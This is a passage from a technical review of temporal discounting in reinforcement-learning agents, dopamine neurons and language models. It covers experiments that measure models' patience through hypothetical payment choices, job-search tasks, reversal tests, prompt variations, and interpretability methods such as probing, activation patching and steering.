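| Equal mixture of γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.992 | 0.746 | 0.462 | 0.224 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.34 | 0.746 | 0.227 | 0.029 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.053 | 0.000 |

The mixture falls steeply at first, like the hyperbola, but then keeps far more of its value. If the gate gives all its weight to one γ, the curve is exponential. Other weights produce other curves, so a state-dependent mixture does not have to be exponential or hyperbolic.

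Weights that depend on the state can also make an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the agent again chooses between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 1.8 at step 2, and the gate puts all its weight on γ = 0.9 at step 0 and on γ = 0.5 at step 1. At step 0, the agent prefers the larger reward, which is worth 1.46 after discounting, to the smaller one, which is worth 0.9. At step 1, the larger reward is worth only 0.9, so the agent takes the smaller one, which is now worth 1. Neither discount factor alone would cause this reversal. Samiei and colleagues did not test whether their agent's preferences reverse in this way.

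### Discount rates in dopamine neurons

Samiei and colleagues based their agent partly on evidence that animal brains learn over several horizons in parallel. When an animal receives an unexpected reward, or a cue that predicts one, its dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the learning error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Neuroscientists can therefore estimate a separate γ for each neuron.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice with four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual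 neurons better than a hyperbola did.

Animals might appear to discount hyperbolically because they average over such neurons, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model. But the recordings do not show that the animals' behaviour depends on this average. The researchers also estimated discounting from how often the mice licked before the water arrived, and found no correlation between this estimate and the neurons' discounting.

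Horizons also differ between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei et al., 2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum. In rats that had learned to associate tones with food a few seconds later, the tones had little effect on dopamine in the dorsolateral part, as one would expect if that part discounts very quickly. The ventral part responded more but was slow to learn which tones predicted food.

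Mohebi and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a neural network with assumed horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. In the model, the longest horizon slows learning because it spans many trials, so food is always on the way whichever tone has just sounded. Artificial agents with a high γ have a similar difficulty. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in Skiing, but only 5 billion to pass it in the first 51 games.

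It is less clear whether animals adjust these discount rates to the task. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons both in the odour task and while the mice watched a virtual track move past on the way to a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that each neuron's rate is partly a stable property of the cell. If so, an animal could still adapt by relying more on some neurons than on others, much as the gate reweights fixed horizons. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, propose that the rate itself depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition in the circuit that drives the dopamine neurons. Stimulating that circuit in mice gave an estimate of 0.53 per second, close to the average in the odour task.

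Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, looked for changes in the neurons' own discount factors. They recorded 43 neurons in six mice, with delays of up to 6 seconds. Campbell and colleagues put the average discount factor in this experiment at about 0.9 per second, so estimates differ considerably between laboratories. When Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay, the discount factors fell (p = 0.04), as expected if neurons adapt to earlier rewards. Removing the shortest delay should have raised them, but the evidence that it did was weak (p = 0.3).

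## How language models trade smaller sooner rewards against larger later ones

Researchers usually study time preference in language models by asking them about hypothetical payments. They treat the answers as choices and look for the discount function that fits them best. They can measure both the level of discounting, which is how much value a payment loses over a given delay, and the shape of the curve. Recent measurements of the level are far lower than those from 2023, and the findings about shape contradict each other.

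### Measuring patience with questions

The simplest test offers a language model two options, such as $1,000 now or $1,200 in a year. Because the model's output is partly random, its answer may change each time the question is asked. Researchers therefore repeat the question and record how often the model chooses the later reward. Some also swap the order of the options in half of the runs, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

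A single choice between a smaller sooner reward and a larger later one gives only a bound on the discount rate. Researchers find the point of indifference by varying one of the amounts until the model picks each option half of the time. Suppose a model can take $1,000 now or a larger amount in a year, and it waits for $1,200 in 20% of runs and for $1,400 in 80%. Its point of indifference is then about $1,300, so it values a dollar one year away at 1,000/1,300, or 0.77, of a dollar now. With continuous compounding, this implies an interest rate of ln(1.3), or 26% a year.

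Repeating the procedure at other delays gives more points, which a fitted curve summarizes. The implied interest rate is the same at every delay for an exponential discounter but falls as the delay grows for a hyperbolic one. With k = 0.3 per year, a hyperbolic discounter's implied rate is 26% over one year and 18% over five.

A quicker instrument is the 27-item questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues developed for people. Each item offers a smaller payment today or a larger one after a delay of between a week and about six months. For every item, there is one value of k at which a hyperbolic discounter would be indifferent. Three of the items show the range:

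| Choice | k at indifference, per day |
| --- | --- |
| $54 today or $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 |
| $55 today or $75 in 61 days | 0.006 |
| $11 today or $30 in 7 days | 0.25 |

Someone who takes the $54 but waits for the $75 and the $30 has a k between 0.00016 and 0.006. The other items narrow the range, and the score is the k consistent with the most answers. Because the scoring assumes a hyperbola, it measures patience but cannot show whether the discount curve is hyperbolic.

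### The impatience of early models

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) examined whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could stand in for people in surveys. They told each model to act as a survey participant who earns a made-up currency called "tokens". The model chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger sum one month to three years later. The larger sum grew at one of seven interest rates, from 5% to 200% a year, so waiting an extra year raised the payment from 1,000 tokens to between 1,050 and 3,000.

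GPT-3.5's choices between earlier and later payments did not depend on the interest rate. It was no more likely to wait the extra year for 3,000 tokens than for 1,050, although it did respond to the amounts when both payments came at the same time. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, because the model ranks options by date first and by size only if the dates are equal. An ordinary discount function cannot describe this behavior, because under such a function a large enough later payment is always worth the wait.

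GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its discount rates were considerably higher than people's. The human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all estimated rates below 100% a year. When they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing, it became more patient, though still less so than people.

Goli and Singh asked the question in 22 languages, and both models were more patient in the ten that do not require speakers to mark the future grammatically. In German, for example, one can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Earlier research had reported that people who speak such languages save more and plan further ahead. Grammar may explain the models' greater patience, but so may translation, because a separate instance of GPT translated the prompts and may have changed their wording. Whatever the cause, a discount rate measured in English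 may not hold for the same model in Mandarin.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. They varied the immediate sum between $0 and $1,000 to find the amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options, asking each question 100 times. Before analysing a model's answers, they checked that it preferred some money to none and that it valued the $1,000 less the later it came. Three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted more steeply than people. This supports Goli and Singh's result for GPT-4, which came from a different procedure, but it is not evidence of how the six models that failed the check discount.

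### Lower rates in newer models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The researchers asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its choice. They ran each question 20 times, then estimated the annual interest rate that most closely reproduced the model's choices. An agent with a constant rate of 5% would take the $100 if the sum offered in one year were below $105.13 and wait if it were above.

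The implied discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 models had rates of 7.5% or less. At 5% a year, a payment five years away is worth 78% as much as the same payment today.

The models' choices were also fairly consistent. Fish and colleagues measured reliability by how closely each model's choices matched those of an agent with one fixed rate, with 1 meaning a perfect match. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and GPT-5 scored 0.98. In a separate test, the prompt stated the user's interest rate, and the models applied it correctly at least 94% of the time on average. Fish and colleagues also tested six models with prompts that gave the user one of 36 names. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in measured rates, and the names had no significant effect.

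Newer models were not always more patient than older ones. The rate for Anthropic's Claude models fell from 11.4% for the oldest to 5.3% for the newest, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest Google model in the set, had a rate of 11.3%, about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are much lower than the early ones, but that may not mean models have learned patience, because the prompts changed too. Goli and Singh's standard prompt told the model to answer as a survey participant and give only the number of an option. Fish and colleagues asked the model to choose for someone else and give reasons. Reasoning alone made GPT-4 more patient. The role may also matter, since Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses differed between playing a person and advising one. A model choosing for a user may compare the offer with what the money could earn elsewhere, as a financial adviser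 would. A fair comparison would test the same models with both prompts.

Kirby's questionnaire would not help much with models this patient. Agents with annual discount rates of 1% and 5% would both choose the later payment on all 27 items and score at the bottom of the scale. Low values of k, such as those researchers measured in the open model Qwen3 in 2026, are therefore easier to interpret when the amounts and delays cover a wide enough range to include a point where the model is indifferent between the two payments.

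### Patience in a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) infer a model's discount factor γ from a job-search task rather than from direct questions about delayed payments. They tell the model that it is unemployed and receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. If it accepts an offer, it earns that wage every day from then on. If it refuses, it collects the benefit and gets a new offer the next day. A more patient agent holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts reveals γ.

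To see how, suppose the benefit is 50 a day and each offer is either 90 or 100, with equal probability. Accepting 90 is worth 90/(1 − γ). An agent that is just indifferent to an offer of 90 expects its next offer to be worth 95/(1 − γ) on average, so refusing is worth 50 + 95γ/(1 − γ). Setting the two equal gives

90 = 50(1 − γ) + 95γ,

so γ = 40/45, or about 0.889. An agent that refuses 90 must have a daily discount factor above this. The researchers also gave the agent a daily chance of dying, which multiplies the discount factor by the chance of survival. With a 2% chance of death, refusing 90 would reveal a γ above 0.907 apart from the risk.

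Cook and colleagues ran this test on open models, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first checked whether each model had a clear lowest acceptable wage. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 nearly always did. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary version on some prompts. Nearly all models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify, because refusing every offer would pay more each day.

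The test therefore measures competence as well as patience. Its main prompt also instructs the model to maximize its lifetime income, so the only reason to prefer early money is the stated risk of death. A model that accepts a low wage may have miscalculated or disregarded the instruction. Many models recognized the puzzle as a well-known job-search problem from economics, so the researchers also disguised it as a decision about selling a good or a financial asset. They concluded that the models' preferences were more fragile in this test than in simple games about dividing money.

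### Hyperbolic or exponential

In a 2025 experiment, researchers offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that GPT-4o valued the same as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to the estimates. The hyperbola fitted closely, but the exponential curve fitted poorly. Across other models, the hyperbola fitted larger models better and the exponential curve fitted them worse. Less random answers from larger models should have improved both fits, so they are unlikely to explain this pattern alone.

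*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, by contrast, reports that language models, unlike people, discount exponentially. The models shared three human tendencies. They were more patient when the amounts were larger (the magnitude effect), and their patience depended on whether the amounts were gains or losses (the sign effect). They also showed the hidden-zero effect, which in people means greater patience when the question spells out what each option leaves out, as in "$100 today and $0 in a month".

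The models did not show the decimal effect, in which people discount round amounts such as $25.00 more steeply than amounts such as $25.12. The paper infers that the models were not simply repeating published findings about people. The absence of hyperbolic discounting is better evidence for this, because hyperbolic discounting is far more widely known than the decimal effect.

The paper also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Large sums of money were closer to words about delay and the future than small sums were. The paper suggests that this closeness draws the model toward the later option when the amounts are large.

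The designs of the other experiments differ in several ways that can affect the shape of a measured curve.

| Experiment | Sooner payment | Later payment | Delay between payments | What the researchers fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in one month | 1,004 to 27,000 tokens | 1 to 36 months | Annual discount rate |
| Ross and colleagues | $0 to $1,000 now | $1,000 | 1 month to 50 years | Hyperbola only |
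| GPT-4o experiment | $1,000 now | $500 to $30,000 | 1 to 60 months | Hyperbola and exponential |
| Fish and colleagues | $100 now | $100.10 to $250 | 1 month to 5 years | Interest rate, overall and by delay |

The findings may conflict because hyperbolic and exponential curves are hard to tell apart when a model is patient. Over five years, a hyperbola with k = 0.06 per year never differs from the best-fitting exponential curve by more than 0.01. With k = 1 per year, the gap reaches about 0.1. An exponential curve would therefore fit GPT-4o poorly only if the model had discounted steeply or if the weight it gave to rewards had dropped suddenly at short delays. In a study of very patient models, small irregularities in the answers could easily make either curve fit better.

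A second explanation is that the magnitude effect interacts with how researchers search for indifference. In the GPT-4o experiment, the sooner payment stayed at $1,000 and the later one varied, so the later payment at the point of indifference grew with the delay. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially at 30% a year when about $1,000 is at stake but at 20% when the later payment exceeds $2,000. Its point of indifference is $1,025 after a month and $2,718 after five years. The implied rate falls from 30% to 20%, as it might under hyperbolic discounting, although the agent discounts exponentially at any given size of payment. Ross and colleagues kept the later payment at $1,000, which limits this problem, but they did not compare the hyperbola with an exponential curve.

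The spacing of the amounts can also distort the result. Suppose an agent has a constant discount rate of 6% a year and the experimenter offers only 1, 1.5 or 2 times the immediate sum. The agent takes the immediate money at a multiple of 1 and waits at 1.5, whether the delay is one month or five years. If the experimenter estimates the switching point as halfway between, at 1.25, the weight on delayed money comes out as 0.8 at every delay. The discount curve would then seem to fall steeply in the first month and level off. To measure the true rate at short delays, the experimenter would need to offer closely spaced amounts just above the immediate sum.

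### What the rates at different delays show

Fish and colleagues used such closely spaced amounts, 10 cents apart for the one-month delay. They report a separate interest rate for each delay, although they did not set out to determine the shape of the discount curve. The last row of the table gives the rates for a true hyperbola that starts at GPT-4o's one-month rate.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
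| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.128 per year | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's discount rate is close to constant, though a hyperbola with a small k would fit about as well. GPT-4o's rate halves between one month and six months and then hardly changes. This fall is not hyperbolic, since the hyperbola's rate barely changes in the first year. In 12 of the 16 models, the rate is higher for five years than for one year, which is inconsistent with both a constant rate and a hyperbola. Some of these differences are small, and a few models answered the five-year questions rather unreliably, but all six Claude models show the pattern.

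Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for the inconvenience of a delayed payment, which could produce a high rate for the shortest delay without a curved discount function. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month and wrote that the extra $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track of it. An agent that discounts exponentially at 8.9% a year and also requires $1.50 for the trouble of waiting would have implied rates of about 27%, 12%, 10% and 9% at the four delays, which is close to Gemini's actual pattern.

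Quasi-hyperbolic discounting would produce nearly the same numbers, with a β of about 0.985. To distinguish it from a fixed cost, a researcher could multiply all the amounts by 100. A fixed cost of $1.50 would then have little effect, while β would still reduce the later payment by the same proportion. A fixed cost could also produce a magnitude effect, since it is a smaller share of larger sums. But it cannot explain the poor exponential fit in the GPT-4o experiment, where the sooner payment was already $1,000.

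GPT-4o is the best case for comparing methods because both experiments tested it. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, it discounted moderately when choosing for a user. In the other experiment, the poor exponential fit suggests much steeper discounting or a sudden early drop. The difference in the shape of discounting may therefore partly reflect a difference in its level, caused by the wording of the questions and the spacing of the amounts. The evidence does not support a general claim that language models discount hyperbolically or exponentially.

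### Why a hyperbolic fit does not show patience

One paper that fitted a hyperbola to GPT-4o's choices concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola has a long tail. This does not follow, because although a hyperbola eventually lies above any exponential discount curve, the weight it gives to a particular date depends on the discount parameter k.

| Discounting | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |
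| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per month | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.0017 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.005 per month | 0.943 | 0.769 | 0.250 |
| Exponential, 5% per year | 0.951 | 0.779 | 0.082 |

In this example, the exponential discounter gives a payment 50 years away almost 50 times as much weight as the impatient hyperbolic discounter does. The hyperbola, with k = 1 per month, overtakes the exponential curve only after about 150 years. The distinction between hyperbolic discounting and patience matters in practice, because Ross and colleagues described the three models they analysed with hyperbolas and still found them less patient than people.

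The GPT-4o experiment also included no delays longer than 60 months. Two discount curves that fit the results equally well can differ enormously at a delay of a century, so any claim about how the model values the distant future extrapolates far beyond the data. To judge how much a model cares about long-term outcomes, we need both its estimated k and its choices over delays of decades. Ross and colleagues tested delays of up to 50 years, but only on models that are now old.

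### Direct tests of preference reversal

A direct test for preference reversals must offer the same pair of payments at two distances from the present, which most of the experiments do not do. Goli and Singh always put the sooner payment a month away to exclude any special attraction of immediate money. In the GPT-4o experiment and those of Ross and colleagues and Fish and colleagues, the sooner payment was always immediate.

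Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the direct test as one of 16 classic psychology questions. They asked models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The human pattern is to take the $100 today but wait for the $110 in the second choice. The researchers asked each model 100 times, with these results for the four largest:

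| Model | Consistent choices | Human pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

GPT-4's consistency does not show that it is patient, because an agent that takes the $100 both times is as consistent as one that waits both times.

Bini and colleagues asked models six questions about preferences, five on risk or the framing of choices and one on time. Across all six, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. This resembles the trend toward hyperbolic fits in larger models but only weakly supports it, because just one question concerned time. Telling the models to think as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to the six questions by only about four percentage points.

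Both choices appeared in the same prompt, so the experiment tested only stationarity in Halevy's sense. A test of time consistency would need to simulate the month passing, let the model remember its earlier choice, and then check whether it switched.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with the interest rates that Fish and colleagues measured. A hyperbolic discounter takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow only if k is above 0.1 per day. An agent with a k that high would value $1,000 in a year at less than $27 today. Gemini 1.5 Pro took the $100 in every run for Bini and colleagues, but in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, its choices over a one-month delay implied a rate of 12.4% a year. At that rate, about $101 in a month would have been enough to make it turn down $100 today.

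No discount function that declines with delay can produce both results. The first requires a weight below 0.91 for a payment one day away, and the second a weight of about 0.99 for a payment one month away. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest reliability score of the 16 models, and the two teams may have used different versions of it, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

The wording of the prompts is a more likely cause. Fish and colleagues asked the model to think through a decision for a user, while Bini and colleagues asked for the model's own preference and had it choose before explaining. Bini and colleagues also took their question from a well-known review of research on time discounting, so the models may have recognized it and given the answer that researchers have reported for people.

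## Whether a stable time preference lies behind the answers

Curve fitting produces a value of k even when a model's answers contradict each other, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's did, or depend mostly on how the question is worded. A fitted curve therefore does not show that the model has a time preference.

Economists treat choices as evidence of a preference only if they stay the same under changes that should not matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, applied six such tests to models choosing between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list or adding a third, clearly worse option could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. These shifts change the choice itself only when two options are almost equally attractive. The experiment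 concerned risk, but a similar weakness in choices about time would be a problem for studies of discounting, because they estimate k from the points where a model is indifferent.

### One model, several discount rates

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's 27-item questionnaire to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They always assigned the models a persona, either the default, "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances", or a patient in treatment after eight years of heroin use. Kirby's original study compared heroin patients with people who did not use drugs.

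The table gives the estimated k per day, the share of answers that this k reproduces, and the present value it implies for $100 received in 90 days.

| Respondent | k | Answers reproduced | Value of $100 in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, default persona | 0.0025 | 89% | $82 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin persona | 0.0041 | 85% | $73 |
| Qwen3-8B, default persona | 0.0016 | 93% | $87 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin persona | 0.0025 | 89% | $82 |
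| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | $87 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | $46 |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | $31 |

All the models look more patient than people, and the heroin persona raises k by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the human factor of 2. But the models are patient only by the standard of this questionnaire, because a k of 0.0016 per day implies an interest rate of 46% over a year, far above the 3.8% to 11.4% that Fish and colleagues measured in other models.

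Rios-Sialer and colleagues then searched for the indifference point of each item. They kept the immediate payment and the delay fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer flipped. They ran the search with the model answering directly, and again with it reasoning briefly before each answer.

| Model and persona | Direct: items with a flip | Direct: median k | Reasoning: items with a flip | Reasoning: median k |
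| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, default | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

With direct answers and the default persona, Qwen3-4B's median k is seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' score. Only the standard questionnaire therefore supports the claim that language models discount several times less steeply than people.

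The two methods can disagree even when a model follows a simple rule. Suppose a model waits whenever the later payment is at least 1.3 times the immediate one, however long the delay. It chooses $54 today over $55 in 117 days, but $75 in 61 days over $55 today, and $30 in a week over $11 today. On the questionnaire, it looks like a patient discounter. But no single k describes the model, because its rule ignores the delay. Its indifference points imply a k of 0.0026 for the 117-day delay, 0.0049 for 61 days and 0.043 for a week.

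A fixed multiple can't explain all of Qwen3-4B's answers, since its highest k was 0.657. At that k, the model would choose to wait a week or more only for at least 5.6 times the money.

Reasoning made the smaller model's answers worse. Qwen3-4B repeated stock phrases about immediate access to money. In one search it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, at one point citing inflation. Its reasoning sometimes contradicted its answer. In one case, its reasoning favored $14 today, but it chose $280 in 19 days. In another search, it gave nearly identical arguments for taking the money now when the later payment was $924 and when it was $925, but answered "now" to the first and "later" to the second.

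Reasoning had a different effect on Qwen3-8B. When playing the heroin patient, it wrote about recovery and self-control and chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 items, the opposite of what Kirby found in patients. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a search without a flip as extreme impatience, but this cannot be right in every case, because a model that waits even for an equal sum also never flips. Answering with reasoning as the heroin patient, Qwen3-8B had 14 such searches. It had taken the immediate money on only five original items, so in at least nine of the 14 it had been willing to wait for the original amount.

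### Deadlines and the order of the options

A second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues used questions that sometimes have a right answer. A model chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts set a deadline by which the investment had to pay off. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 arrived in time. The researchers tested 30 models on 960 prompts, which varied the deadline, the amount, the labels, the order of the options and the description of the situation.

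The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year investment when it could not arrive in time, and how often they gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the options. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Model | Impossible choice: 1, 2 and 5 years | Same answer after swap: 1, 2 and 5 years |
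| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was wrong about half the time because it nearly always chose the option listed first. Changing the ten-year payment made almost no difference. Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, made the possible choice in 95% to 100% of cases.

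Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years, instead of reasoning about delivery dates. Their evidence is an abrupt switch, from almost no long-term choices below ten years to 99% at ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same switch, because the larger payment arrives after exactly ten years. Moving that payment to year three would distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence of a shortcut is better for the smaller Claude models, whose choices depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

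A model can handle dates correctly and still lack a stable time preference. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time if it came second in the list and 17% if it came first. Near-indifference probably doesn't explain this, because an agent with a fixed discount function could be indifferent at only one of the three amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly chose the ten-year investment in either order.

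Even those three results provide little evidence about patience. An agent with a constant discount rate prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if its rate is below 17% a year, and it prefers $500,000 in ten years if its rate is below 34%. An agent that discounts at 2% and one that discounts at 15% would therefore give the same answers to every question that doesn't involve a deadline.

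### How prompts change the answers

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far an instruction can shift a model's choices. They showed 12 models a list of eight choices between a sum of a few cents and a later payment, and asked each model for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. Each answer corresponds to a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They subtracted the average factor when models were told to be "present-oriented" from the average when they were told to be "future-oriented", so the largest possible difference was 0.33.

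Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, came close to 0.33, and both generate reasoning before they answer. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, gave less patient answers when instructed to be future-oriented.

A high score shows that a model understands and follows the instruction, but a low score can come from either rigid or random answers. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question. Only the models with identical answers could have a stable time preference, but they might just be repeating a favourite number, since the prompt allowed only a number as the answer.

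The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when placed in a disaster, but being told they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no difference. When told to act as an AI, they chose patiently. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models have internalized a future orientation for themselves. But "an AI" is also a role assigned by the prompt, so the models may be playing a far-sighted character, as they do when told to act as a finance minister.

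A preference should at least respond to delay in the right direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay D and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. They then fitted the probability of waiting with

P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b₁D + b₂r),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model is equally likely to wait or not when

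r = −(b₀ + b₁D)/b₂.

For an ordinary discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the required premium rises with the delay. Qwen3-4B instead required smaller premiums for longer delays, which no discount function that declines with delay can produce. It chose gambles over a guaranteed sum almost exactly when their expected value was higher, so it did not have trouble comparing amounts of money in general. Qwen3-8B required larger premiums for longer delays, as expected, but discounted very little over short ones.

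### Looking for the preference inside the network

If one internal mechanism produced a model's answers to many different questions about time, that would be evidence of a stable time preference rather than a separate response to each prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for such a mechanism in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text in 36 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It does this with an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a second component that processes each token separately.

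The first experiment trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a text took a short-term or a long-term view. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. Any model that understands such text must represent this difference somehow, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the difference to make choices.

Activation patching tests this directly. The researchers ran two prompts that differed in one sentence, which set a deadline of eight months. With the sentence, the model chose $20,000 in six months, and without it, $500,000 in ten years. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying them at layer 20 had little effect on the choice, but copying them at layer 24 completely reversed it. The model stored the information at the deadline sentence, and attention retrieved it around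 the point where the model began to answer.

Patching many such pairs and estimating each component's influence from gradients also pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially the attention component of layer 24. This is only a rough location, because these layers make up more than half of the network. They also carried unrelated information. For example, a probe could detect from them whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error, with 95% accuracy.

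A more important limitation is that most of the patched pairs involved a deadline. Only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt, and patching had much weaker effects on them, mostly in the attention components of layers 21 and 22. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model processes a stated deadline than of what it prefers without one.

### Steering the answers

Researchers can also change a model's answers by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activations at layer 22 raised the odds of long-term answers relative to short-term ones by a factor of 3.4 per token. When the model gave open-ended advice, adding the difference produced phrases such as "future-ready",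 while subtracting it produced advice to stay calm and deal with urgent matters. This steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate.

This could be only a change in vocabulary, because a language model scored the open-ended answers partly by counting words about time, and the researchers did not check whether steering changed k.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested steering on choices about money. They used the larger Qwen3-32B and derived their steering direction from 400 questions on topics such as project planning, with answers that contrasted time horizons such as the next 30 days and the next ten years. The model then advised a user who could have one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. For each delay, the researchers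 estimated the indifference multiplier, which is the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model began to recommend waiting.

| Steering at layer 40 | Average indifference multiplier | Recommended waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The gap was widest at ten years. Under short-term steering, the model chose the earlier payment even when the later one was 100 times as large, which implies a discount rate of at least 46% a year. Under long-term steering, it accepted a later payment less than 1.8 times as large, which implies a rate below 6%.

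The strongest steering was a large disturbance, more than a third the size of the model's normal activations at most layers. But random directions of the same size had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either option, so disruption alone does not explain the result. Mráz and Shenk caution that their direction may also represent urgency or abstraction, since short-term answers tend to be more concrete. They did not compare steering with asking the model to think long-term. In travel planning, moderate long-term steering with the same direction produced more sensible itineraries, while very strong steering produced worse ones.

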